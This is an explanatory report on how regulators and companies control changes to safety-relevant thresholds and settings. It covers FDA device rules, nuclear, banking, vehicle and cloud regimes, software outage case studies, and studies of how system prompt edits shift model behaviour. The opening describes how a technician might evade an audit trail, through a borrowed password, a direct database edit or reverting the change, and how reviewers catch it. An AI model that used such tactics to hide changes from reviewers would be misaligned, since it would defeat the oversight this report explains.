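Suppose a technician measures a batch at 94.6%, just below the 95.0% limit. He changes the limit to 94.0% instead of reporting a failure, and the system passes the batch.

In a well-run laboratory, the technician's attempt to change the limit fails because his account lacks permission to edit limits. In a small laboratory he may also be the system's administrator, and if so, the edit succeeds and the audit trail records his name, the time, and the old and new values. A reviewer reads the related entries before releasing the batch and finds no approved change request for the new limit. Restoring the old limit would not help the technician, because the trail would then contain two unexplained changes.

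The technician might instead use a colleague's password. The audit trail would then name the wrong person, but it would still show that the limit had changed. If he altered the database directly, the trail might show nothing, and someone would have to compare the current settings with the baseline to discover the change. That would work if the limit were still 94.0%, but if he had already changed it back, only a backup or a separate log of database activity could expose him. Comparing the settings every night instead of once a year gives him much less time to change the limit back undetected.

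When the company discovers the edit, it starts a second procedure. The quality unit restores the limit of 95.0%, holds the batch and investigates the original result as a failure. Staff use the time stamps to find every other batch that the system checked against the wrong limit, and the company may have to recall some of them. The company also investigates why the technician was able to make the edit, because reprimanding him would not stop others with the same access from doing it again.

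These safeguards depend on someone reviewing the records. In 2005, FDA inspectors found that the quality unit at Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in New Jersey, had not reviewed the audit trails in its laboratory data system before releasing batches. Analysts had been replacing failing results with passing ones, and the company had electronic evidence of this the whole time. It eventually recalled its entire product line.

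### Less paperwork for low-risk software

Device makers also use software in their factories, and for years many of them tested all of it in much the same way. An employee followed a script, took a screenshot at each step and filed the result, even for functions that could hardly affect a patient. The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality System Software*, finalised in September 2025, advises device makers to fit the effort to the risk.

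The manufacturer first identifies what it will use a software function for, then considers what would happen if the function failed. The FDA treats the process risk as high if a failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety, as with software that controls the temperature at which a machine sterilises implants. Such a function generally warrants *scripted testing*, with written steps and an expected result for each. For a lower-risk function, such as a chart of monthly production, the manufacturer can use *unscripted testing*, in which a knowledgeable person tries to break the software without following fixed steps. The record can be a short note of what the tester examined, what problems appeared and whether the software is acceptable. The manufacturer can also rely on a supplier's own testing if it has good reason to trust that testing.

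The guidance moved effort from producing documents towards finding faults, but manufacturers must still validate factory software and control changes to it. The shift is sensible, but it makes the first judgement about risk more important. For example, Anthropic's instruction to keep Claude Code's answers short would probably have been judged a low-risk change of style, yet it hurt coding performance.

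### When a changed device needs a new submission

Software that is a medical device or part of one comes under different rules. Most moderate-risk devices reach the US market through a *510(k)*, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. A new kind of low- or moderate-risk device can use the *De Novo* route. The riskiest devices need *premarket approval*, for which the manufacturer must provide evidence of safety and effectiveness directly.

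FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes when a change to a device requires a new submission, which depends on how the device was authorized. A device with a 510(k) needs a new one if a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change to its intended use. For a device with premarket approval, any change "affecting the safety or effectiveness" generally requires a supplement, whether or not the effect is significant.

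If a software change could cause serious harm, good test results alone do not exempt the manufacturer from a new submission. The FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes gives manufacturers a series of questions for deciding whether a change needs a new 510(k). A change that only strengthens security, or only returns the device to its cleared specification, usually does not. For other changes, the manufacturer asks whether the change creates or alters a risk of significant harm that the cleared device does not adequately control, whether it requires a new or altered safeguard against such harm, and whether it could significantly affect the clinical performance that users depend on. A yes to any of these questions generally means a new submission. If every answer is no, the manufacturer records its reasoning and releases the change without asking the FDA.

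The size of the edit hardly matters under these questions. A team might rewrite thousands of lines of code for a settings menu without needing a new 510(k), but need one for changing a single number, the score above which a device reports a suspected stroke, because that number determines how many strokes the device misses.

### Approving changes in advance

Manufacturers of AI devices often want to retrain them as data accumulate, but a new submission for each retrained model would be slow. The number of AI devices with FDA authorisation grew from fewer than 100 in 2018 to more than 1,247 by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. In December 2022 the US Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a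 new submission, provided it follows the plan exactly.

The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025 to replace the December 2024 version. The FDA Group, a consulting firm, reported that the revision removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy. The technical content appears largely unchanged. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the August text and describes the same three parts and six worked scenarios as the earlier version. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer must follow a plan once the FDA has authorised it.

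The first part of a plan, the *description of modifications*, lists the planned changes. The FDA wants these to be few, specific and testable. A manufacturer might propose retraining on new data to improve accuracy, supporting more types of camera, or improving performance for a group of patients whose data were initially scarce. The manufacturer must also state how often it expects to update the device and whether each update will be automatic or manual. Changes can be global, meaning the same on every device, or local, meaning adapted to a particular hospital or patient. For local changes, the plan should explain which conditions justify the difference. The FDA will consider fully automatic updates, but it suggests that manufacturers limit how far these can change the device.

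The second part is the *modification protocol*, which contains the method for each change and has four components:

- **Data management** covers how the manufacturer will collect new data, establish the correct answers and keep the test data away from the developers.
- **Retraining** covers which parts of the model may change and what will trigger a new round of training.
- **Performance evaluation** covers the study design, the measures, the statistical tests and the results that count as a pass.
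- **Update procedures** cover how the manufacturer will install the change, inform users, monitor the device and, if necessary, return to the previous version.

If a modification fails its evaluation and the manufacturer cannot trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, it must record the failure and leave the device unchanged. The manufacturer should compare each new version with both the previous version and the original to limit gradual decline over repeated approvals. It must also check performance that the change was not supposed to affect. The FDA recommends a table that links each modification to its methods, much like the table in a drug maker's validation file.

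The *impact assessment* describes the benefits and risks of each modification, including the risk of bias against some patients, and how the protocol will control those risks. The manufacturer considers each change by itself, then how the changes affect one another, and finally their cumulative effect. The last two steps matter because changes that each look beneficial can do harm in combination, as seems to have happened in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

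A plan cannot cover changes that would give the device a new intended use, and the FDA will seldom accept a plan that changes the patients or conditions a device is for. Changes that the manufacturer did not foresee also fall outside the plan. In one of the FDA's hypothetical scenarios, a company retrains a hospital monitor and finds that it can now predict a patient's collapse. The company needs a new submission before it can advertise this ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. Similarly, the maker of a skin-lesion tool could use its plan to add support for two more smartphones, but not to add support for a heat-sensing camera or to offer the tool directly to patients.

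A listed change also needs a new submission if the manufacturer departs from the protocol. In another scenario, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains its model as planned but has to use a different method of determining the correct answers. The maker needs a new submission even if the result is just as good. Marketing a device that deviates from its plan generally breaks US law, and the FDA can seize the product or seek a court order. Changes to the plan usually need the FDA's approval too.

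The FDA also recommends that makers use the labelling to tell users that the plan exists and, after an update, to describe what changed, the evidence for the change and the device's current performance. A new version needs a new device identifier if the device must carry one. Hospitals can therefore tell two versions apart, which chatbot customers often cannot do.

### Moving an alarm threshold under a plan

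None of the FDA's scenarios involves moving a decision threshold alone. The closest is the plan for the hospital monitor, whose maker wants to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms. The maker must show that false alarms fall significantly and that *sensitivity*, the share of real emergencies the monitor detects, stays within a fixed margin of the original device's.

The same structure could cover a threshold. Suppose the monitor gives each patient a risk score between 0 and 1 and sounds an alarm above 0.50. The plan might let the maker raise this threshold to at most 0.60 if false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity drops by no more than 2 percentage points from its original level. The maker tests a threshold of 0.55 on stored recordings of 1,000 emergencies that its developers have never seen. The monitor detects 910 of them, compared with 920 at the old threshold, so sensitivity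 falls by 1 percentage point.

The maker also has to allow for chance, because another 1,000 emergencies would give a slightly different result. With 10 lost detections in 1,000, the 95% confidence interval for the true loss extends to about 1.8 points, which is inside the margin, so the change passes on sensitivity. With 2 lost detections in 200 emergencies, the measured loss would still be 1 point, but the interval would extend to about 3.6 points. That is outside the margin, so the threshold would have to stay at 0.50. If the maker later wants to try 0.58, it must measure the loss from the original 0.50. A threshold of 0.65 would be outside the plan however well it performed.

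The FDA might reasonably hesitate over such a plan because it expects the modifications in a plan to maintain or improve safety or effectiveness. Raising the threshold on an unchanged model reduces false alarms but misses more emergencies, whereas retraining can reduce both. The maker would have to argue that nurses respond better when the monitor interrupts them less, and that this outweighs the ten missed emergencies. The guidance leaves room for this argument because the FDA's list of suitable modifications is not exhaustive.

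Apple's Irregular Rhythm Notification Feature 2.0, which uses pulse data from a watch to look for signs of atrial fibrillation, is one of two authorised devices that come close to this example. Its plan lists software modifications that define "the region of potential changes" to its algorithms and includes a protocol for testing those modifications, as Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* reports. A region of permitted changes is much like a range of permitted thresholds, but the published description does not establish that Apple may change a threshold.

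The other device, Fibresolve, helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The manufacturer has used its plan to update the device. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the device correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the developers had to show that the new version was no worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients. A threshold change could go through the same tests, since it alters sensitivity and specificity.

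### How often companies use these plans

Most manufacturers don't have a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. The FDA did not finalise its first guidance on these plans until December of that year, so the figure mostly reflects early adopters. But Patryk Dabek of Washington University and colleagues examined devices from 2023 to 2025 and also found that most manufacturers were not using plans, which they called a "missed opportunity", according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI enabled devices*.

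The counts may understate manufacturers' interest in plans. If the FDA and a manufacturer cannot agree on a plan, the agency may authorise the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan, and the device then looks like one whose maker never proposed one. Some companies may have no use for a plan. It helps only if the manufacturer can predict its changes and write the tests before it has the new data, and a company that expects to make only small changes does not need permission for them.

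There is much less evidence on how well the plans work. The Fibresolve case shows that a manufacturer can update a device under a plan, but one case is not enough to establish whether devices with plans improve faster or harm fewer patients than devices without them. The count of authorised plans also leaves out how many updates manufacturers have made under them, how many failed their tests and how many had to be reversed. A specialist quoted by Citeline had trouble even finding out which devices had plans and what the plans contained.

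## How do other industries decide which changes need permission?

Regulators cannot review every change to a power plant or a bank's software, so they have to let operators make some changes without permission. The FDA decides which medical device changes need permission based on their possible effect on safety, and the EU's AI Act uses the term "substantial modification". Nuclear, banking, vehicle and cloud regulators each use a different test, so changing a decision threshold may require permission under one of their rules but not another.

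### Nuclear plants: eight written criteria

The owner of a US nuclear plant must write a safety analysis report that describes the plant and analyzes possible accidents, such as a broken cooling pipe. The federal regulation 10 CFR 50.59 (eCFR, *Changes, tests, and experiments*) governs later changes, with the report as the baseline.

An owner can change the plant or its procedures without permission only if the change leaves the *technical specifications* alone. These are part of the licence, and they include the settings at which the most important automatic protections act. The change must also avoid all eight of the rule's criteria. Four of them concern more than a minimal increase in risk:

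- how often an accident in the report would happen
- how likely important safety equipment is to malfunction
- how serious the consequences of such an accident would be
- how serious the consequences of such a malfunction would be

The owner also needs permission if the change could cause a new type of accident, could cause a malfunction with a result the report does not cover, or would exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material. The eighth criterion applies when a change departs from the report's methods of calculation. Without it, an owner could make a harmful change look harmless by switching to a more favourable method.

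Suppose a reactor shuts down automatically when its pressure reaches a certain value, and the engineers want to raise that value to avoid needless shutdowns. If the value is in the technical specifications, they need a licence amendment however small the increase. An alarm in the control room may not be in the technical specifications. In that case, if the safety report assumes that operators will respond within ten minutes of the alarm, the engineers must use the eight criteria to evaluate any change that makes it sound later. If neither the report nor its analyses depend on the alarm, they can change its setting without an evaluation.

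Until 1999, a nuclear plant's owner needed approval for any change that might increase the likelihood or consequences of an accident, which made even trivial changes slow. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then relaxed the rule to allow "minimal" increases without approval. For consequences, its staff proposed counting an increase as minimal if it used up no more than 10% of the gap between the calculated value and the regulatory limit. An advisory committee objected that the staff had not sufficiently justified the figure, and asked for a clearer explanation of how to manage incremental changes.

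An example with invented numbers shows the committee's concern. If the limit on a radiation dose is 25 units and the plant's calculated dose is 15, the gap is 10 and the owner can add a tenth of it, or 1 unit. The gap is then 9, so the next change can add 0.9. After ten such changes the calculated dose is about 21.5, and the owner has used up almost two-thirds of the original safety margin without asking permission. The staff's proposal also included a guideline value for each accident, which could stop the increases sooner.

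The owner must keep a written evaluation that explains why each change did not need an amendment, and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. Inspectors can therefore challenge the owner's judgement, though possibly long after the change.

The method works because the owner has already analysed the accidents in detail. It may not fit newer plants whose licences rely more on estimates of probability, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*. The NRC has issued separate guidance for these plants, but to use it, owners must request exemptions and propose licence conditions. A chatbot provider would have a more basic problem because it has no comparable list of analysed accidents from which to measure an increase.

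### European banks: limits in per cent

Banks must fund part of their lending with their own capital so that they can absorb losses. Some European banks use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are. Each loan counts towards a total called the *risk-weighted exposure amount*, and riskier loans generally count for more. The minimum capital is a percentage of this total, so a bank needs less capital if a new version of its model makes the same loans look safer.

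The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) therefore sets limits on how far a change can reduce the total:

| Effect of the change on the risk-weighted exposure amount | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| Falls by 1.5% or more across the whole banking group | Get approval first |
| Falls by 15% or more for the loans the model covers | Get approval first |
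| Falls by at least 5%, but less than 15%, for those loans | Give two months' notice |
| Any smaller fall, or an increase | Report afterwards, at least once a year |

Suppose a banking group has a total of €300 billion, of which €20 billion comes from mortgages. A change to the mortgage model that removes €1 billion lowers the mortgage figure by 5%, so the bank must give notice. A change that removes €3 billion needs approval because it lowers the mortgage figure by 15%, even though it lowers the group's total by only 1%.

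The regulation also lists types of change that need approval or notice regardless of their numerical effect. A bank must not split one large change into several small ones, and if it is unsure how to classify a change, it must choose the strictest category that might apply. These provisions close a gap left by the NRC's 10% figure, at least when the small changes belong together.

The numerical limits apply only to changes that make loans look less risky. A bank that moves a cut-off and makes its loans look 20% riskier crosses none of them, even if the new estimates are badly wrong. A change can also avoid the limits by making some borrowers look safer and others riskier while the total stays the same. The limits protect the bank's capital, but they are a poor guide to whether the model treats individual borrowers correctly.

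In March 2026 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts these rules, proposed a revision. Its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards On amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) keeps the limits of 1.5%, 15% and 5% but shortens the list of changes that always need approval. Supervisors had received so many applications that banks were waiting a long time to use better models, including ones that fixed known faults. The EBA also considered relying on the limits alone, which would have removed about 70% of the approvals of the previous three years. It thought that was too many, partly because the effect of a fundamental change may not appear until economic conditions change.

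A bank would still need approval to replace a simple linear model with a neural network, for example, or to make a change that fundamentally alters how the model ranks borrowers. The bank itself would decide how to measure the change in ranking and how large a change counts as fundamental.

Two other parts of the draft are directly relevant to thresholds. One covers the rules a bank uses to decide that a borrower has defaulted. The bank would count every borrower whose classification changes, in either direction, and divide by the number of defaults before the change. If 1,000 borrowers were in default and new rules add 60 and remove 50, the number of defaults rises by only 10, but the ratio is 110 to 1,000, or 11%. Approval depends on whether the ratio exceeds a level the bank has set. A similar count would be useful for a safety classifier. Moving its threshold changes decisions in one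 direction only, but replacing the classifier can block some requests that were previously allowed and allow others that were blocked, while the overall block rate hardly changes.

The other part covers the tests a bank uses to check its models. If the bank lowers a test's pass mark or removes a test without replacing it, it must notify its supervisor two months in advance. If it makes its tests stricter, it can report the change afterwards. This distinction is sensible because a company can make a worse model look acceptable just by relaxing the test.

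The draft cannot take effect until the European Commission endorses it. In July 2026 the EU's legal database still listed the 2015 version as current.

### US banks: guidance without a fixed line

American regulators leave much more to the bank. For fifteen years their main text on the subject was a letter known as SR 11-7, which advised banks to validate their models and any material changes to them. On 17 April 2026 three agencies replaced it with the guidance announced in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no percentage above which a change needs approval and does not require banks to notify anyone.

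Under supervisory guidance, banks should match their effort to how much they rely on a model and how much harm an error could do. The guidance recommends that people with enough expertise, independence and influence challenge the developers' choices, and that the bank keep checking a model's results against what actually happens. The frequency and scope of changes are one factor in deciding when to validate. Regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

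The definition of a model leaves some doubt about whether thresholds are included. It covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates, and excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them. A program that estimates a customer's chance of default is clearly a model. A bank that uses the rule "decline anyone above 8%" should probably treat it as part of the model if it chose 8% from a statistical analysis, even though the rule might look like a fixed rule outside the guidance. The cut-off determines who gets a loan, so it would be odd to validate the estimate but not the cut-off.

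A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but ordinary machine-learning models remain in scope. A bank that uses a chatbot must therefore choose suitable controls through its general risk management, with no specific advice on what to do if the supplier edits the system prompt. The agencies plan to ask the public for information on generative and agentic AI. In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy CRA, still described that request as planned.

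### Vehicles: a number tied to the approval

In most of the world outside North America, a carmaker needs *type approval* before it can sell a new model. An authority or its testing service examines a representative vehicle, and the approval covers every vehicle built to the same design. This system became harder to maintain once carmakers could change brakes and steering by sending software to cars already on the road.

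UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, covers software updates to vehicles. The text reproduced in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156* defines a software update to include "a change of the configuration parameters". The rules therefore apply even when a carmaker sends out a new threshold without changing the program.

The carmaker must assess whether each update affects any type-approved system, changes any value used in the approval, or adds functions the vehicle lacked when the authority approved it. It must also consider whether the old test results still cover the modified vehicle. It records the configuration before and after the update, including the relevant parameters. If the update affects the approval, the carmaker notifies the authority, which can accept the change or require new tests.

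Approved software can carry an identifier called an *RXSWIN*, where X is the number of the UN regulation that covers the system. Emergency braking in cars comes under Regulation 152, so its identifier is an R152SWIN. An inspector can read the identifier through the car's diagnostic port. The carmaker keeps a register of the software versions each identifier covers, along with data such as checksums (short codes computed from a file) that show whether anyone has altered the software. It must also be able to check that the versions in a component match the register.

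The identifier changes only when a software modification leads to a new or extended approval. Suppose a carmaker makes the emergency brake react slightly later to reduce false alarms. If the change requires an extension, the identifier changes and an inspector can see the difference. If the brake still fits the existing approval, the identifier can stay the same although the car behaves differently. As with the name of a model snapshot, an unchanged identifier shows only that certain things have not changed. The carmaker's records should still contain the new setting, and the carmaker must be able to tell the driver about changes to the vehicle's functions when it sends updates wirelessly.

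The regulation has a larger gap for functions that have no type approval. A carmaker could change how readily a voice assistant refuses a request without altering any RXSWIN.

The rules on identifiers changed on 4 June 2026, when amendments became binding, according to the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) describes the amendments as an update to the RXSWIN provisions. A working-group paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs interprets the new version to mean that a carmaker updating registered vehicles needs an identifier for every type approval it assesses, unless it plans no software updates for the system that approval covers.

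### Government cloud services: notice instead of permission

FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies cloud services for use by federal agencies, used to require providers to request permission for significant changes. Many companies therefore ran a separate version of their product for the government, so that they could keep improving the commercial one without waiting. In February 2026, FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* announced that providers could notify agencies instead, partly so that the government would get new features sooner.

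A significant change, in the definition that FedRAMP takes from federal security standards, is one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". The provider sorts such changes by type under the rules in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026):

- **Routine recurring changes** need no notice. Examples are ordinary patches, new firewall rules and performance tuning.
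- **Adaptive changes** are less regular and need some planning. The provider notifies its customers within 10 business days after finishing. Adding a model to an AI service that already has approval is one example.
- **Transformative changes** alter the service's risks or what customers must do. The provider gives notice 30 business days before starting and again 10 days before, then reports within 5 business days of finishing and within 5 of completing its checks. An example is a new AI feature that trains on federal customers' data.
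- **Class changes** move the whole service to a different certification level and require a new assessment.

Each notice includes the reason for the change, its effect on customers and the name of the approver. In an emergency, the provider can act first and supply the paperwork afterwards. A provider that breaks the rules may have to seek advance approval again under a corrective plan. Providers could adopt the system from July 2026, and most must follow it from 2027.

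A threshold change is hard to place in these categories. An earlier FedRAMP draft described an adaptive change as one that "adjusts existing components or functionality", and raising a classifier's threshold seems to fit. But a provider that adjusts its thresholds every week could call this routine tuning and send no notice. Only changes made regularly can be routine, so a provider that adjusts its thresholds often can justify this more easily than one that rarely does. Changing a threshold for harmful medical advice might not even count as a security change.

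### One moved threshold, five results

The table sets out how a moved threshold would fare under each set of rules.

| Rules | What the decision depends on | A moved threshold they would catch | One they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | Effect on the accidents in the safety report | A shutdown setting in the licence | An alarm that the report does not rely on |
| EU bank models | Mainly the fall in risk-weighted exposure | A cut-off that makes loans look much safer | A cut-off that makes loans look riskier, or swaps errors between borrowers |
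| US bank guidance | The bank's own view of the risk | A cut-off within an important model | A cut-off treated as a simple rule, or any setting in a generative AI system |
| Vehicles | Effect on an approved system | Later emergency braking that needs a new or extended approval | A voice assistant's refusal setting |
| US government cloud | Type of change and how regular it is | An unusual change that weakens security | Frequent retuning |

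Under all five, the operator first classifies the change itself, and it usually has a reason to prefer the lighter category. The nuclear rule counters this with a written evaluation that inspectors can read. The EBA's draft would have a bank's independent reviewers check the category as well as the model. FedRAMP requires providers to record how they classified each change and to produce those records on request. US bank guidance has the weakest check, because a bank need not report its decision to anyone.

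The European limits are the easiest to apply consistently, since two people with the same data should get the same percentage. They are also the easiest to satisfy with a change that causes harm the percentage doesn't measure. The nuclear criteria cover more kinds of harm, including unfamiliar ones, but applying them requires experts and a thorough safety analysis. For AI services, a combination like the EBA's draft looks more promising than either approach alone. A few kinds of change would always need approval, and a measured limit would apply to the rest.

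### Settings that escaped the controls for code

All of these rules depend on somebody recognising a change and assessing it before it takes effect. In three well-known failures, the company had controls for its software but gave less scrutiny to a setting or data file that could cause the same damage.

Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, nearly collapsed in 2012 because it reused a setting. New code in its system for sending customers' orders to stock exchanges used a *flag*, a marker on each order, that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it in the software. In 2005 it had moved the code that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, without retesting the function.

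A technician installed the new code on seven of the eight servers but missed the last one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check. On 1 August 2012 the flagged orders reached all eight servers. On the eighth, they activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders long after it had filled the original ones. While handling 212 customer orders, the system made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Staff then removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg there too. Knight lost more than $460 million and investors had to rescue it. Another trading firm, Getco, took it over the following year.

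Requiring permission would not have helped much, because Knight had approved the new code but installed it incorrectly. Comparing the live servers with the approved version would have found the error on the eighth server. UN Regulation 156 requires carmakers to be able to make this kind of comparison. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined Knight $12 million and required it to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. In 2014 the SEC adopted rules that require stock exchanges and clearing agencies to set their own written criteria for which system changes are material, and to report those changes every quarter. The rules do not cover most brokers.

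CrowdStrike's failure in July 2024 was a clearer case of weaker controls for data. Its Falcon program protects computers from attack and runs deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole machine. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind on the program itself, but CrowdStrike also sent data files, often several times a day, that defined the suspicious behaviour it should detect. Those files went to all customers at once, including those who had chosen to delay new versions.

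On 19 July, one file required the program to examine a 21st value, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value in the 21st place, so the mismatch had caused no failures. This time the program tried to read beyond the end of its list and crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had passed the file because it, too, was written to expect 21 values. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate it had disabled 8.5 million Windows machines, many of which needed repair by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment. The insurer Parametrix put the direct losses of the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

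CrowdStrike corrected the count, added a check that stops the program from reading past the end of the list, and hired two outside firms to review its code and quality controls. It also began to release data files in stages and gave customers more control over when they receive them. The staged rollout is probably the most useful of these measures because it limits the damage from faults nobody thought to test for.

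Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had a failure in November 2025 that began in a machine-learning system. Its bot detector scores how likely each visitor is to be human, and website owners can block visitors with low scores. The detector relies on a *feature file*, which lists the characteristics its model uses. Cloudflare's software rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it across the whole network to keep up with new kinds of bot.

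On 18 November, engineers changed access permissions in a database. The query that built the feature file then returned duplicate entries, and the file grew past the software's limit of 200 features, although the model normally used about 60. The software crashed instead of rejecting the file, and visitors to sites including X and ChatGPT saw error pages. Good and bad files alternated for a while because only part of the database had the new permissions. The service kept recovering and failing, and engineers at first suspected an attack. They stopped the bad files after about three hours, and all systems were working normally by 17:06 UTC, almost six hours after the trouble started.

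An older version of Cloudflare's software, which some customers were using, kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites that blocked likely bots also blocked real people. This had the same effect as moving the threshold to its strictest setting, although nobody had changed the threshold.

Cloudflare promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as data from customers, and to add more switches for turning off a faulty feature everywhere. Less than three weeks later, on 5 December, engineers disabled an internal testing tool through a settings system that reached the whole network within seconds. The change exposed an old bug, and about 28% of the company's web traffic failed for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare then promised to release configuration changes gradually and watch for problems, as it already did with new software. Under FedRAMP's categories, the rebuilt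 feature file would almost certainly have counted as a routine change, which providers can make without notifying anyone.

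## What do edits to system prompts and sampling settings do?

A chatbot with a bad system prompt keeps answering, a little differently, so the provider can learn what an edit did only by comparing answers from before and after it. Cloudflare's bad feature file was easier to notice because it crashed the software.

### How far a prompt edit can move a model

Changing the role or tone that a prompt gives a model can have a very large effect. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) describes an experiment on two Google models that paired a neutral or security-focused system prompt with a neutral or security-focused user request. The experiment measured recall, the share of cases a model should flag that it does flag.

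| Model | Wording of the user's request | Recall with the neutral system prompt | Recall with the security system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Neutral | 52.8% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Stresses security | 67.4% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Neutral | 45.1% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Stresses security | 71.1% | 93.1% |

The security prompt raised recall by an average of 32.0 percentage points on Gemini 3 Flash and 37.4 on Gemini 2.5 Flash across the two requests. Rewording the request raised it by 0.9 and 10.6 points, respectively.

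The two edits also interfered with each other. Under the neutral system prompt, the security wording in the request raised Gemini 3 Flash's recall by 14.6 points, but under the security prompt it lowered recall by 12.8. On both models, the two edits together did worse than the security prompt alone, though a team that had tested each edit separately would have expected the combination to work best. Recall doesn't count false alarms, so a model that flags everything scores 100%, and some of the gain may have come from flagging more harmless cases.

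Most prompt edits are smaller than a change of role. Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that changing the spacing and separators in a prompt could move the accuracy of an older model, Llama 2 13B, by up to 76 points. In the best-documented recent case, the length limit in Claude Code's prompt lowered one test score by only 3%. The effect also appeared in a model for which Anthropic had not written the limit.

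Some experiments find that the choice of model matters more than the prompt. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) measures how well chatbots leave users in control of their own decisions. It gave nine models 600 tests under four conditions, including no system prompt, a prompt that asked for this behaviour and one meant to discourage it. Two Claude models led the rest by at least 21.4 points in every condition, but models in the middle of the ranking changed order. A company choosing between two mid-ranked models could therefore pick the wrong one if it relied on scores obtained with a prompt other than its own.

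*PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models use long-term memories about a user, compared shortened prompts in the style of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. It found no systematic difference, and in one category GPT-5.2 scored 0.58 under all three. But the comparison used only 50 samples, so it could easily have missed a shift of several points.

*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) looks for unwanted habits that models pick up from patterns in their training data. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts greatly reduced these failures but did not eliminate them. The detailed instructions may have worked as Anthropic intended, or other kinds of extra context might have had a similar effect.

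*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) offers a possible reason why effects vary so much. It examined the internal activity of 17 models, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights, under different prompts. Instructions about persona or format changed this activity deeply, while safety instructions barely did, even though traces of the prompts were detectable at every layer. Deeper changes tended to go with larger effects on behaviour (correlation 0.76). If the pattern also holds for the largest commercial models, adding a sentence about safety may change behaviour less than a provider expects, and adjusting the tone may change it more than expected.

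### Prompts grow and instructions collide

Real system prompts are far longer than the ones in most experiments. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) analysed 407 system prompts from 62 companies. Anthropic had published 31 of them. The others came from leaks or users' reconstructions, so they may be incomplete or altered.

An automatic classifier assigned 58% of the words to instructions about tools and procedures and about 5% to safety policy. It labeled 35 of 48 checked passages correctly, so these shares are rough, but the gap between them is wide.

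The official prompts give a dated history of edits. Over 12 releases of the Claude Sonnet prompt, the average update added or removed a total of 1,319 words and changed the prompt's length by 362 words. Because a replaced word counts as both one removed and one added, the average update was equivalent to rewriting about a fifth of a 3,000-word prompt. If behaviour shifts after an update of that size, the provider has to remove passages one at a time to find the cause, as xAI and Anthropic both did.

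Long prompts also accumulate instructions that can conflict. Patsakis and colleagues found that 286 of the 407 files contained language asking for both brevity and thoroughness. Another pattern, found in 116 files, was a ban on lists together with a requirement for lists, tables or similar formatting, and 85 files contained instructions both to ask clarifying questions and not to ask them. These counts do not prove that the instructions contradict each other, since a prompt can sensibly ask for short replies to greetings and long ones to research questions. But the model has to select which instruction applies, and an editor who strengthens one may weaken the other without noticing.

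Parts of a system prompt also go out of date. A 34,900-word prompt for Anthropic's Cowork agent contained 922 references that could expire, such as dates, web addresses and model names. Of these, 753 were mentions of just 15 model names, and renaming a single model could leave dozens of lines wrong.

It is less certain whether length itself does harm. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) collects claims about system prompts from the research literature, including an observation that longer and more complex prompts produced worse answers. It also quotes the opposite view, that an expertly written prompt can be critical to good answers. Patsakis and colleagues studied only the text and leave open whether the differences they found change how deployed systems behave.

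### Does a published prompt show how a system behaves?

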